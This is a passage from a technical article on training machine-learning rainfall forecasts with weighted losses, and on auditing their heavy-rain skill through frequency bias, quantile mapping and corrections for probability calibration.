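| 15 | 0.125 / 0.188 | 0.142 / 0.272 | 0.488 / 0.620 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 2.4 |

For every 100 events of at least 10 mm, the weighted model correctly forecast 16 more and gave 38 more false alarms. About 70% of the additional warnings were false, compared with 59% of all its warnings. The additional warnings are still worthwhile for anyone who loses more than 2.3 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. The user from the earlier example, who breaks even at twenty false alarms per hit, should prefer the weighted model.

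At 10 mm, the raw MSM forecasts scored close to the weighted model, with a hit rate of 0.408, a false alarm ratio of 0.620 and a CSI of 0.245. At 15 mm, they found more events than the weighted model, with a hit rate of 0.319, and had an almost identical CSI of 0.190. Correcting the MSM with a squared-error loss reduced its root-mean-square error from 2.759 to 2.344 mm but also removed many of its heavy-rain forecasts, which weighting largely restored.

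The study gives no root-mean-square error for the weighted model, so we don't know whether it kept the lower overall error. In theory its error should be above 2.344 mm. If it rose most of the way back to 2.759 mm, the weighted trees would offer little beyond the raw forecasts. The agency's own corrected product had an error of 2.726 mm and a CSI of 0.210 at 15 mm, the highest of the four.

The experiment also changes both the weights and the loss they multiply. In preliminary tests at a few sites, the combination did better than either change alone. Since the unweighted Tweedie deviance still targets the mean, the large rise in frequency bias probably comes mainly from the weights.

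Results differed widely between sites, which the pooled figures don't show. At Saitama, near Tokyo, the hit rate at 10 mm rose from 0.154 to 0.496 and the frequency bias from 0.18 to 0.96. The weighted model gave only 1.3 extra false alarms per extra hit there, and its CSI was 0.340, compared with 0.194 for the agency's product. At Kamikawa, an inland site in Hokkaido, the hit rate at 10 mm rose only from 0.027 to 0.052. At 5 mm the hit rate fell from 0.185 to 0.149 and the frequency bias from 0.35 to 0.31. A weight that increases with rainfall can't lower the best possible forecast, so this fall must have another cause, such as the change of loss, the tuning or too few heavy cases to learn from.

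The small number of cases also limits what the Saitama result can prove. Its printed hit rates and frequency biases are consistent with a total of 260 forecasts of events above 10 mm and 117 of events above 15 mm. Each three-hour period is counted 13 times, once for each forecast range, so these totals correspond to only 20 and nine separate periods, and one or two storms could account for much of the gain.

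### Weighting by lightning instead of rain

The weight can depend on something other than rainfall. In *Event-Aware Loss Design for Forecasting of Convective Precipitation and Lightning*, Lee, Yang and Kim (2026) gave more weight to places where lightning struck, because most extreme rain in Korea comes from thunderstorms. Their network turns ECMWF forecasts into 2 km maps of rain amount and the probabilities of rain and lightning. It is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to distinguish the forecast rain maps from real radar maps. This pushes the forecasts towards realistic patterns.

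The weight for each class, lightning or no lightning, is one divided by the square root of that class's frequency. If lightning occurs in 1% of cells, a cell with lightning counts about ten times as much as one without. Lee and colleagues then smooth the weight map to remove sharp edges and apply it to the errors of all three outputs.

Lightning is unknown when the forecast is made, so this weight also shifts the best forecast. Let *q* be the chance of lightning, *r* the weight of lightning cells relative to others, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the mean rain with and without lightning. For squared error on plain rainfall, the best forecast is

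(*rqm*₁ + (1 − *q*)*m*₀) ÷ (*rq* + 1 − *q*).

If a place has a 10% chance of lightning, and an average of 20 mm of rain falls with lightning and 1 mm without, the true mean is 2.9 mm. With *r* = 10, the forecast that minimizes the weighted loss rises to 11 mm. The forecast stays at 10 mm for a place that expects 10 mm of steady rain and has no chance of lightning. The weight therefore raises forecasts only where lightning is possible, so it does not help with heavy rain from clouds that produce no lightning. Lee and colleagues train on the logarithm of rain, so the weight shifts their forecasts on that scale, but in the same direction.

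They trained the GAN on data from 2021 to 2024, with and without the lightning weight, and tested both versions on June to August 2025, up to five days ahead. At 1 mm in six hours, both had a frequency bias close to 1, and at 10 mm they performed similarly. At 20 mm, the unweighted GAN forecast too few events, while the weighted one had a frequency bias near 1 and the highest hit rate and CSI of the models compared. The ranking was the same at 40 mm, but every model scored lower. The improvement in CSI at 40 mm was statistically significant two to four days ahead, but the confidence intervals overlapped at one and five days.

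Lee and colleagues plot false alarms but do not discuss how much these changed, and they do not report root-mean-square error. They also show six storms from 2025, including one on 16 and 17 July that brought more than 400 mm of rain in places. On three days of scattered showers, the unweighted GAN missed the convective rain that the weighted one produced. Rain fell in all six cases, so they don't show how often the weighted model forecasts showers on dry days. The scores for the whole summer are much stronger evidence because they count those false alarms, although they cover only one season.

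The weighting probably inflated the probabilities in Lee and colleagues' lightning forecasts. They had to set the cutoff for forecasting lightning at 75% to make the model forecast it about as often as it occurred, and calibrated forecasts of such a rare event would rarely reach 75%.

### Matching the distribution without weights

Cao, Li and colleagues, in *Enhancing Machine Learning Models for Nowcasting and Short-Term Forecasting of Precipitation*, compared weighting with a different remedy. Their loss keeps plain squared error and adds a penalty for having the wrong mix of light and heavy values. To calculate the penalty, they sort the forecast values on each map from largest to smallest, do the same with the observed values, and compare the two lists:

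loss = (1/*N*) Σ(*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)² + ω × (1/*N*) Σ(*y*₍ᵢ₎ − *x*₍ᵢ₎)².

Here *N* is the number of cells, *y*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ are the observation and forecast in cell *i*, and *y*₍ᵢ₎ and *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the *i*th largest observed and forecast values on the map. ω sets the strength of the penalty.

The main test used radar data from storms in the United States, with 5,088 events for training and 1,872 for testing. The networks forecast the liquid water in the column of air above each 1 km cell for the next hour. Cao and colleagues compared plain squared error, squared error with larger weights for intense values, and their own loss:

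| | Squared error | Weighted squared error | Distribution matching, ω = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | Lowest | Highest | Between the two |
| Hit rate | Lowest | Highest | Between the two |
| False alarm ratio | Lowest | Highest | Between the two |
| Frequency bias | Well below 1 | Well above 1 | Closest to 1 |
| CSI for the heaviest category | Lowest | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |

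This is the only one of the four experiments to cover all the measures, and its results confirm the drawbacks that theory predicts. The weighted model caught the most heavy rain but had the most false alarms and the largest overall error. A second test, of rain up to 12 hours ahead, gave a similar ranking. Neither remedy improved the CSI much, so the choice between them depends mainly on the user's needs. Someone for whom a miss is very harmful may still prefer the weighted model because it catches more heavy rain.

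The earlier example of a storm that is certain to drop 50 mm on one of fifty equally likely cells shows why distribution matching gets the frequency right. For each loss, the table gives the forecast that minimises it and that forecast's squared error summed over the map, using the Hong Kong weights of 1 for 0 mm and 30 for 50 mm.

| Loss | Best forecast | Total rain on the map | Expected squared error |
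|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 mm in every cell | 50 mm | 2,450 |
| Weighted squared error | 19 mm in every cell | 949 mm | 18,627 |
| Distribution matching, ω = 1 | 25.5 mm in one cell, 0.5 mm in the rest | 50 mm | 3,063 |
| Distribution matching, ω = 10 | 45.5 mm in one cell, 0.09 mm in the rest | 50 mm | 4,475 |
| Distribution matching, ω = 100 | 49.5 mm in one cell, 0.01 mm in the rest | 50 mm | 4,852 |

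Weighting makes the whole map too wet. Distribution matching keeps the total right and restores the peak, so it produces a frequency bias near 1 by design. However, the inputs contain no information about where to put the peak. With ω = 10, the frequency bias at 40 mm is exactly 1, but the peak is in the right cell only one time in fifty, giving a hit rate of 0.02 and a false alarm ratio of 0.98.

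The experiments also show that a forecast can match the overall distribution of rainfall values and still put heavy rain in the wrong places. Raising the penalty weight ω from 1 to 10 improved the forecast of a heavy-rain centre in a thunderstorm on 18 August 2019. At 100, the map had finer structure, but the heavy rain moved to the wrong places. The distribution was almost the same at 10 and 100, so the stronger penalty reduced accuracy without improving the distribution. Because the method sorts values across the whole map, too much rain in one storm can also offset too little in another. Cao and colleagues warn that this may distort maps with several separate storms, and suggest matching the distribution over smaller areas instead.

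### How much weight was enough

The published weights vary widely in size, and two further models help show why those sizes are hard to compare. Neither model has an unweighted version, so neither can be used to measure the effect of weighting.

| Model | What the weight depends on | Largest weight relative to smallest | Outputs that receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRRRCast | Observed reflectivity or hourly rain | 3 (also tried 5) | Reflectivity and hourly rain |
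| Trees for 18 Japanese sites | Observed three-hour rain | Up to 10, tuned for each site | Rain, the only output |
| Korean GAN | Observed lightning | About 10 if lightning occurs in 1% of cells | Rain amount, rain probability, lightning probability |
| Mumbai radar model | Observed reflectivity | 2.5 | Reflectivity, the only output |
| US diffusion model | Size of the target value | About 20, in one part of the loss | Correction to an earlier map or forecast |

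The Mumbai model shows that a mild weight may not be enough. In *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net*, Sunil, Rashid and colleagues (2026) forecast radar reflectivity up to 90 minutes ahead. Their loss weights are 1 below 15 dBZ, 1.3 from 15 to 25 dBZ, 1.8 from 25 to 35 dBZ and 2.5 above that. The loss also penalizes errors at the warning thresholds, and the network has a component that amplifies signals from intense echoes.

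Even so, the model forecast 30 dBZ echoes too rarely, with a frequency bias of 0.72 at 7.5 minutes ahead and 0.49 at 90 minutes. Calculated from the printed CSI and frequency bias, the hit rate fell from 0.51 to 0.24 over that range and the false alarm ratio rose from 0.29 to 0.51. The model forecast 20 dBZ echoes too often, with a frequency bias of 1.23 at 90 minutes. A weight that starts at 15 dBZ also encourages moderate echoes, which may have added to this excess. Sunil and colleagues found an overall error of 4.75 dBZ at 85 minutes, against 5.46 dBZ for assuming no change in the radar picture.

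The loss in *A Diffusion-Based Framework for High-Resolution Precipitation Forecasting over CONUS* emphasizes large values less than its stated weights suggest. The weight *w* on absolute error rises from about 1 for a value of zero to 21.5 for large values, but this weighted error makes up only a fifth of the loss. The other four-fifths is the absolute error divided by σ, the amount of noise added in training. One unit of error therefore adds 0.8/σ + 0.2*w* to the loss. At σ = 1, a large value counts about five times as much as a value of zero. The ratio is only 1.5 at σ = 0.1 and 15 at σ = 10. The developers also selected training areas partly for their rain, which adds emphasis beyond the weights.

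A developer therefore can't copy a cap on the weights from one model to another. The right cap depends on how much heavy rain the unweighted model misses, whether it forecasts means or random draws, and how the target is transformed, if at all. The Japanese tree models started with a frequency bias of 0.28 at 15 mm, and weights of up to 10 raised it only to 0.72. HRRRCast produces full-strength storms even without weights, which may be why a cap of 3 was enough.

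A more systematic way to choose the shape of the weight curve is to base it on how often each rainfall amount occurs, although this doesn't determine how strong the weighting should be. Rainfall amounts become rarer roughly exponentially as they increase, so a weight that grows exponentially can offset their rarity. The weight needs a cap because it grows fastest where there are the fewest observations.

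Restricting the weight to a few outputs also limits its side effects. Carpenter and colleagues chose reflectivity and hourly rain because these have the most extreme values and matter most for severe weather. Both already counted more in the loss than any other variable, fifty times as much as surface pressure, so the extra weight, capped at 3, made storms count even more relative to everything else the network had to learn.

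### Choosing the strength

The safest way to choose a cap is to train the same model with several caps, including 1 (no weighting), and change nothing else. A reasonable series is 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. Using a smaller or coarser version of the model can reduce the computation needed, as it did for HRRRCast, but the developer should then check the chosen cap on the full model.

The unweighted model's frequency bias shows where the weight should start to rise. For the Japanese trees, the bias was 1.31 at 1 mm and 0.68 at 5 mm. They already forecast light rain too often, so the weight could have stayed at 1 up to a few millimetres. For a diffusion model, the frequency bias also gives a lower limit for the cap on the weight. If the unweighted model forecasts an event half as often as it occurs, even an ideal weight can't correct the bias with a cap below 2.

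For each cap, the developer should plot hit rate, false alarm ratio, frequency bias and root-mean-square error side by side, with separate plots for each warning threshold and forecast range. Suppose the validation period contains 100 events and the runs give these invented results:

| Cap | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Root-mean-square error (mm) | Extra false alarms per extra hit |
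|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2.30 | – |
| 2 | 34 | 36 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 2.33 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 40 | 54 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 2.38 | 3 |
| 5 | 44 | 82 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 1.26 | 2.49 | 7 |
| 10 | 46 | 130 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.76 | 2.75 | 24 |

Users can decide where to stop from the last column. A user who loses five times as much from a miss as from a false alarm should accept the step from 2 to 3, which adds three false alarms per extra hit, but not the step from 3 to 5, which adds seven. A user who loses twenty times as much should go on to 5 and stop there.

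The average over all warnings would mislead this second user. At a cap of 10, the model averages 2.8 false alarms per hit, far below the limit of twenty, even though each of the last two hits added 24 false alarms. Choosing the cap with the frequency bias closest to 1 would give every user a cap of 3, regardless of how many false alarms they would accept for an extra hit.

Root-mean-square error matters to users who need rainfall totals. In the invented results, it rises by 3% when the weights are capped at 3 and by 20% when they are capped at 10. If one system serves both a reservoir operator and a flood warning service, the developer can train one rain output with an unweighted loss for the totals and another with a weighted loss for the warnings.

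The Japanese study automated the choice of weights with a single score for each site. The score is the geometric mean of the CSI at every whole millimetre from 1 to 20, minus a penalty for a frequency bias away from 1 at four thresholds. This is convenient when there are many sites, but the score builds in preferences that no user has stated. A frequency bias of 0.5 at one threshold lowers the score by only 0.035, while a threshold without any hits lowers it much more. The study replaces a CSI of zero with one in a million, so losing the last hit at 20 mm, where the CSI might otherwise be 0.1, cuts the geometric mean by 44%. At a site with few storms, a single lucky hit can therefore determine which weights are chosen.

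A manual sweep with small samples needs the same caution. The developer should train the model more than once at each cap, because runs with the same cap differ by chance. The developer should also compute confidence intervals by resampling whole storms or days, since neighbouring cells and repeated forecasts of the same storm are not independent. If the intervals for two caps overlap widely, the smaller cap is better because it distorts the forecasts less.

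The plots should also include the unweighted model at several lower warning cutoffs, in case a lower cutoff gives the same hits and false alarms without retraining.

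## Checking whether the model places rain better or only predicts more of it

A weighted model usually issues more warnings than an unweighted one, and more warnings alone can raise its scores. To find out whether it also chooses the right places better, a developer can compare the two models at the same number of warnings. Suppose 100 events occur in 10,000 forecasts, with these invented results:

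| | Unweighted model | Weighted model | Unweighted model, lower warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Hits | 30 | 70 | 68 |
| False alarms | 10 | 130 | 132 |
| False alarm ratio | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Frequency bias | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CSI | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Wasted cost if a miss wastes 20 and a false alarm 1 | 1,410 | 730 | 772 |

The weighted model finds 40 more events than the unweighted one. With a lower threshold and no retraining, the unweighted model finds 38 more than before and achieves about 64% of the weighted model's gain in CSI and 94% of its saving in cost. The remaining difference of two hits could easily be chance.

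By the earlier rule for cutoffs, extra warnings raise the CSI if more than CSI/(1 + CSI) of them are correct. For the unweighted model that threshold is 21%, and 38 of its 160 extra warnings, or 24%, were correct. Rare events have much lower scores, so far fewer of the extra warnings need to be correct. At a CSI of 0.05, they help if more than one in 21 is correct. A model that forecasts rare events too seldom can therefore often raise its CSI by simply forecasting them more often.

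### Giving every model the same correction

Instead of adjusting each warning threshold, a developer can rescale the finished forecasts and keep the thresholds fixed:

1. Set aside forecasts and observations that play no part in training or in the final scores. Keep each storm entirely on one side of the split.
2. Fit an order-preserving map for each model on these held-out data. The usual choice is a quantile map, which replaces each forecast value with the observed value of the same rank.
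3. Apply each model's map to its test forecasts without refitting it, and score them at the original thresholds.
4. Report the share of the difference that the map removed, which is 1 − (difference after ÷ difference before). Give each model's frequency bias beside it, before and after.

Quantile mapping replaces each forecast *x* with *G*⁻¹(*F*(*x*)), where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the forecasts and *G* that of the observations. For continuous amounts, the rescaled forecast reaches a threshold *t* exactly when the original forecast reaches *F*⁻¹(*G*(*t*)). The mapping therefore has the same effect as giving each model its own warning threshold, chosen so that the model forecasts the event as often as it occurs.

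In the example, both models would then issue about 100 warnings. If the unweighted model had 52 hits and the weighted one 53, their CSIs would be 0.351 and 0.361, and the map would have removed about 71% of the original difference.

Each model needs its own quantile map, because a shared map would favour the model whose data were used to build it. A map can lower forecast values as well as raise them. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) compares its forecasts with those of a physical system that produces too much heavy reflectivity, so it applies a quantile map to that system's output at each forecast range.

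Rescaling a forecast with a strictly increasing map cannot improve its ranking of places. If a model forecasts 8 mm in one place and 5 mm in another, the first value stays larger after rescaling. *proxymate* (2026) proves that such a map leaves discrimination unchanged, because every comparison of an event with a non-event still has the same result.

The same holds for the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cutoff. Gneiting and Walz (2019) explain in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* that this curve depends only on ranks. Rescaling can move a model along its curve but cannot raise the curve. In the example, the unweighted model's curve passes through a hit rate of 68% at a false alarm rate of 1.33%. The weighted model reaches 70% at 1.31%, slightly above that curve,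 and only this small gap suggests better ranking.

The guarantee holds only if all the places in the comparison share one mapping. With separate mappings, a 10 mm forecast might become 20 mm in a wet valley and 12 mm on a dry plain, which adds information about the local climate and can change how the forecasts rank. A mapping with flat stretches, such as a cap, can also change the curve, because it gives different forecasts the same value. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) shows this for a recalibration method that merges neighbouring forecast values.

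### The FreeKnob audit

Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026), in *A Free Knob*, applied the test to published nowcasting models and released it as a software package, FreeKnob. Their main data come from SEVIR, a collection of storm radar images from the United States. The models forecast 12 frames from the previous 13, on a grid of 384 by 384 pixels. Each pixel shows the liquid water in its column of air, on a scale from 0 to 255. The highest threshold in common use is 219, about 32 kg per square metre, and one pixel in 1,238 reaches it.

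Papers often report scores at this threshold after max pooling, which divides the map into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and counts a block as an event if any pixel in it reaches 219. Pooling reduces the penalty for small displacements but increases it for forecast peaks that are too low. A sharp observed storm puts many blocks over the threshold, while a smooth forecast of the same storm can leave most of them just below it. In one SEVIR event, 94 observed blocks reached 219, but only 16 forecast blocks did.

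Munim and colleagues split 1,872 test events in half, fitted a quantile map for each model on one half, and scored the models on the other. As a check, they included persistence, a forecast that repeats the last radar image. Its values are real observations, so its frequency bias is already close to 1. The map changed its CSI by at most 0.8%.

The other models changed much more. EarthFormer is a neural network for nowcasting. CasCast first makes a forecast with a network of the same architecture, its backbone, and then adds detail with a diffusion model. The table gives the second model's CSI relative to the first at a threshold of 219:

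| First model → second model | Frequency bias | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthFormer → CasCast backbone | 0.281 → 0.172 | −29.5% | +5.3% |
| CasCast backbone → full CasCast | 0.172 → 1.037 | +109.1% | +12.9% |
| EarthFormer → full CasCast | 0.281 → 1.037 | +47.4% | +18.9% |
| Persistence → EarthFormer | 1.020 → 0.281 | +8.2% | +31.3% |

The first row compares two released checkpoints (sets of trained parameters) of the same architecture. They differ by 29.5%, a gap that readers would normally attribute to a better design. Their order also reversed at five of the six thresholds. Two teams trained them with different recipes, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

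The second row tests the claim by CasCast's developers that the diffusion stage raised the CSI by 91.8%. In the audit's own run, the stage raised it by 109.1%, from 0.147 for the backbone to 0.307 for full CasCast. Rescaling alone raised the backbone to 0.264 and left full CasCast at 0.298, which removed 88% of the diffusion stage's relative gain. Fitting the rescaling maps on events from before the test period removed 96%.

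Two other versions of the test removed more than the whole gain, leaving full CasCast slightly behind its own backbone. One chose a separate shift or multiplication for each threshold and pooling method, and removed 105% of the gain. The other fitted the quantile map after pooling, and removed 106%. The audit therefore shows that most of the gain in CSI doesn't require better placement, but it leaves open whether the diffusion stage places extremes better or worse.

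Fitting the map after pooling matters when pooling averages each block, because mapping the values first can change the order of the blocks. For example, a block with values of 0 and 10 averages 5, and a block with values of 6 and 6 averages 6. An order-preserving map that squares every value before pooling changes these averages to 50 and 36, so the first block now ranks higher. Taking the maximum of each block instead of the average avoids this problem.

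The audit made 450 comparisons, covering every pair of six systems at six thresholds with five pooling methods. Fitting the map after pooling reversed the winner in 64 of them. In 46 of these, the 95% intervals excluded zero both before and after. Most reversals involved small differences in CSI. The comparisons are also far from independent, because they reuse the same six systems. The more two systems differed in how far their frequency biases were from 1, the more their difference in CSI changed, with a correlation of 0.896.

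The equitable threat score, another common measure, does not solve the problem. It subtracts the hits expected by chance from the CSI's counts, but the map still removed 88% of CasCast's relative gain in this score.

The audit also covers global forecasts of daily rain. Three days ahead, the AI model FuXi forecast 50 mm of rain only 16% as often as it occurred. Its CSI was 0.025 below that of ECMWF's physical model before rescaling and 0.082 above it afterwards. The forecasts were scored against ERA5, on which FuXi was trained and whose downpours are too weak, so the comparison may favour FuXi.

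Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, reached a similar result with probabilities. They used a method from *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) to convert each model's forecasts into the probability forecasts with the lowest CRPS that keep the model's own ordering. They then scored only the part of each distribution above a high threshold. GraphCast's daily rain forecasts contained more information than those from ECMWF's physical model at every lead time they tested, even about record amounts. A model can therefore forecast too little heavy rain, as GraphCast did in Korea, and still rank places well. But this test measures potential skill, because it fits the conversion on the test data, and it too used ERA5 as the reference for rain.

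### Rarer events gain more from rescaling

The released SEVIR models can't show how rarity affects models trained for a particular threshold, because nobody retrained them for each one. Munim and colleagues therefore built a smaller task. A network estimates satellite infrared temperature from coarse weather data, and an event is a temperature at or below a chosen limit. They trained it with weighted squared error, using five random seeds and two weighting schemes at each of six limits, then rescaled its output:

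| Share of pixels with the event | CSI before | CSI after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.3% | 0.267 | 0.261 | −2.3% |
| 11.5% | 0.199 | 0.196 | −1.8% |
| 6.4% | 0.138 | 0.137 | −0.9% |
| 3.1% | 0.058 | 0.074 | +27.7% |
| 0.9% | 0.012 | 0.035 | +202.1% |
| 0.3% | 0.009 | 0.030 | +250.8% |

The largest percentages partly reflect low starting scores, since the average CSI never rose by more than 0.024. They also exclude four runs that scored zero before rescaling. The scores in the table use only scenes with enough event pixels. With every scene included, the gain ranged from 11.7% for the most common event to 92.2% for the rarest.

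Rescaling more than tripled the CSI of models already trained with extra weight on the rare event. Weighting had evidently left much of the amplitude error uncorrected. The sweep included no unweighted models, so it doesn't measure how much the weights helped, and its results are for cold infrared temperatures rather than rain.

### What this implies for weighted training

The audit compares released systems that differ in architecture, training and sampling, so applying its results to a single model trained with and without weights is an inference. Gneiting's theorem makes the inference reasonable, because the weights mainly shift the forecasts upwards in a flexible, well-trained network.

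The same effect may contribute to the published gains from weighted training. The weighted trees in *Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning* and the weighted HRRRCast of Carpenter and colleagues both forecast high values more often than their unweighted counterparts, so their better scores reflect more frequent warnings as well as any improvement in ranking. Rescaling both versions in each study would separate the two effects.

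A study of daily rain in West Africa comes closer to such a test. In *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*, Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta (2026) trained two networks with a loss that adds a penalty to the absolute error when a forecast is too low. The penalty is largest when the observed rain is heavy for its location, and it at most doubles the loss for a low forecast. Both networks still forecast too little heavy rain.

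The researchers then fitted quantile maps on the 2019 and 2020 rainy seasons and applied them to the next four seasons. Mapping cut the lead of the larger network, a U-Net, over DeepESD from 0.019 to 0.002 in CSI at 40 mm. Its lead in correlation shrank much less, from 0.032 to 0.024, so it still tracked rainfall in general better. The maps varied by place and month, so they could change the ranking between places. Both networks were trained with the same loss, so the result concerns the choice of network and inputs rather than weighting.

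Weighting can change how two days rank, which an order-preserving map cannot do. For example, the Hong Kong weights rank the example day above a day certain to bring 10 mm. That ranking is right for a 50 mm warning but wrong for a 10 mm warning, so the test has to cover each warning threshold separately.

An unweighted model trained to predict the probability of 50 mm of rain would also rank the example day higher. Including such a model in the comparison shows whether the weights helped the network learn or only changed how it summarises the same possible outcomes.

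The choice of cutoff also matters when comparing models that output probabilities. *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks* (2025) gives formulas for a loss that weights events and non-events by the inverse of their frequencies. For a score equal to the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, these weights move the best cutoff from the event's overall frequency to 0.5. If an event happens 1% of the time, the unweighted model's best cutoff is 0.01, so comparing both models at 0.5 would put it at a large disadvantage.

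Chance differences between training runs can also be very large. Munim and colleagues trained a crowd-counting network five times, changing only the random seed. Its frequency bias ranged from 0.002 to 1.146 and its CSI from 0.002 to 0.319.

### A gain with frequency bias still below 1

A model can achieve a higher CSI for heavy rain without forecasting too much of it. Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues checked this in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) for a generative model that turns noise into a radar forecast in four steps, guided by a forecast of how the rain will move. They compared it on 8,096 SEVIR sequences with AlphaPre, which gives one forecast without random sampling.

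For their main results they draw 16 forecasts and average them, which places the rain well but flattens its peaks. They then replace the values in the average, rank by rank, with values from the 16 separate forecasts. The scores at a threshold of 219 were:

| | CSI | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | FSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPre | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.295 | 0.104 | 0.258 |
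| Flow-map model, plain average | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.283 | 0.101 | 0.258 |
| Flow-map model, rescaled average | 0.097 | 0.107 | 0.498 | 0.213 | 0.411 |

The model's frequency bias was 0.213. It would have been above 1 if the model had raised its CSI by covering too large an area with heavy rain, so Nagashima and colleagues conclude that the model recovers heavy rain that blurred forecasts lose. Compared with AlphaPre, the model adds about 2.2 false alarms per extra hit, so the extra forecasts are useful to anyone for whom a miss does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm.

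However, a bias below 1 doesn't show that the model ranks places better, and the bias still doubled. In the table, the plain average and AlphaPre forecast the event about equally often and have the same CSI, hit rate and FSS. The gain appears only after rescaling, which keeps the order of the pixels within each forecast. At the lower threshold of 181, the plain average scored slightly higher than AlphaPre (0.161 against 0.157).

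The rescaling may still add information, because it uses a different mapping for each forecast. If the 16 members indicate that one storm will be unusually intense, the rescaling raises that storm's values more than another's. A single mapping for all of AlphaPre's forecasts couldn't do that. Rescaling AlphaPre's forecasts on held-out data and scoring them again would show how much of the gain remains.

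### What the test misses

Accurate rainfall amounts are valuable even if they add nothing to the ranking. Flood models that take rainfall in millimetres need realistic amounts, and so do users who have no archive of past forecasts with which to correct new ones. Munim and colleagues agree that correct magnitudes are predictive skill, but they object to treating a higher CSI as proof of better placement. Better raw amounts help little if a weather service already rescales its forecasts, but if it doesn't, the raw scores measure the forecasts its users receive.

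In West Africa, rescaling raised the U-Net's hit rate at 40 mm from 0.20 to 0.35, but it also raised the false alarm ratio from 0.53 to 0.72, adding about 4.5 false alarms for each extra hit. The root-mean-square error rose from 8.61 to 9.96 mm. Rescaling with a quantile map also requires enough past cases of heavy rain. Sagna and colleagues capped their map at the observed 99th percentile for each place and month, and the rescaled U-Net still forecast amounts above 100 mm only 74% as often as they occurred.

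Rescaling each pixel separately can't restore the shape of storms either. After rescaling, the U-Net's rain fields had only about 4% of the observed variability at a scale of 100 km. A generative model in the same study produced realistic detail at that scale, but a single forecast from it had a CSI of only 0.115 at 40 mm, against 0.162 for the U-Net before rescaling. Users who need realistic storms, for example to simulate runoff, therefore need to check the structure of the rain fields separately.

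An overall frequency bias near 1 can hide opposite errors at different forecast ranges. With one rescaling map for all ranges, CasCast's backbone had a bias of 1.16 in the first forecast frame and 0.10 in the twelfth. When Munim and colleagues fitted a separate map for each frame, using as much data for each as for the single map, rescaling removed 76% of CasCast's gain instead of 87%. The gain that remains after rescaling therefore depends on the choice of map and does not directly measure better placement. Developers should report it by forecast range and for more than one kind of map.

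A frequency bias of 1 is also only a convenient common reference for comparing models. If a user's costs are known, the developer should choose each model's warning threshold to minimise those costs on held-out data, then compare the models' costs on the test data.

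## Correcting probabilities after weighting or resampling

A user who sets a warning threshold based on costs needs probabilities that match observed frequencies, but giving events extra weight in training makes the probabilities too high. For a yes-or-no event, such as 50 mm of rain in a day, a short formula gives the size of the error, so a developer who knows the weight can often correct the error without retraining.

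### How a weight changes a probability

Let *p* be the true probability of the event and *q* the probability that the model reports. The usual training loss for probabilities is cross-entropy, which equals −log *q* when the event happens and −log(1 − *q*) when it does not. If every event has weight *k* and every non-event has weight 1, the expected loss is

−*kp* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

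Setting the derivative to zero gives *kp*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), and therefore

*q* = *kp* ÷ (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the inverse:

*p* = *q* ÷ (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)).

The Brier score leads to the same result, because this is Gneiting's theorem on weights for a variable with only two outcomes. Some values are:

| True probability | Reported with *k* = 3 | Reported with *k* = 20 |
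|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 5% | 14% | 51% |
| 10% | 25% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |

A weight of *k* multiplies the odds by *k*. For example, a weight of 20 turns a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, into odds of 20 to 19, or a 51% chance. This adds log *k* to the log-odds of every forecast.

Resampling has the same effect, whether a developer repeats each event *k* times or undersamples by keeping all the events and only one non-event in *k*. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derive the relation for random resampling. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give its inverse in terms of the share of non-events kept, 1/*k*.

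Putting *q* = 0.5 into the inverse gives *p* = 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 20 that is 1/21, or 4.8%, the right cutoff for the earlier user who loses 20 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. A weighted model that warns at 50% and a calibrated model that warns at 4.8% therefore issue the same warnings if both have learned equally well. Users with different costs can also use the calibrated model's probabilities to set their own cutoffs.

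Those other users can make poor decisions if they use the weighted model's probabilities uncorrected. Someone for whom protection is worthwhile above a 10% chance should wait until the model reports 69%. If they act at a reported 10% instead, they act on a true chance of 0.55% and accept up to 180 false alarms per hit instead of nine. The formula also helps interpret the 75% cutoff that Lee and colleagues needed for lightning. If lightning occurs in 1% of cells, their weights correspond to *k* of about 10, and a reported 75% means a true chance of roughly 23%.

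The inverse is exact only if all events have one weight and all non-events have another. The Hong Kong weights don't meet this condition because they rise with the amount of rain. On the example day, they raise the chance of 50 mm from 2% to 26%. Applying the inverse with *k* = 30 gives 1.2%. This is too low because the 10 mm outcome counts as a non-event here but has a weight of 10. The correct *k* is the average weight of the events divided by the average weight of the non-events. It is 17.3 on this day and differs from day to day.

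### A test on heavy rain in France

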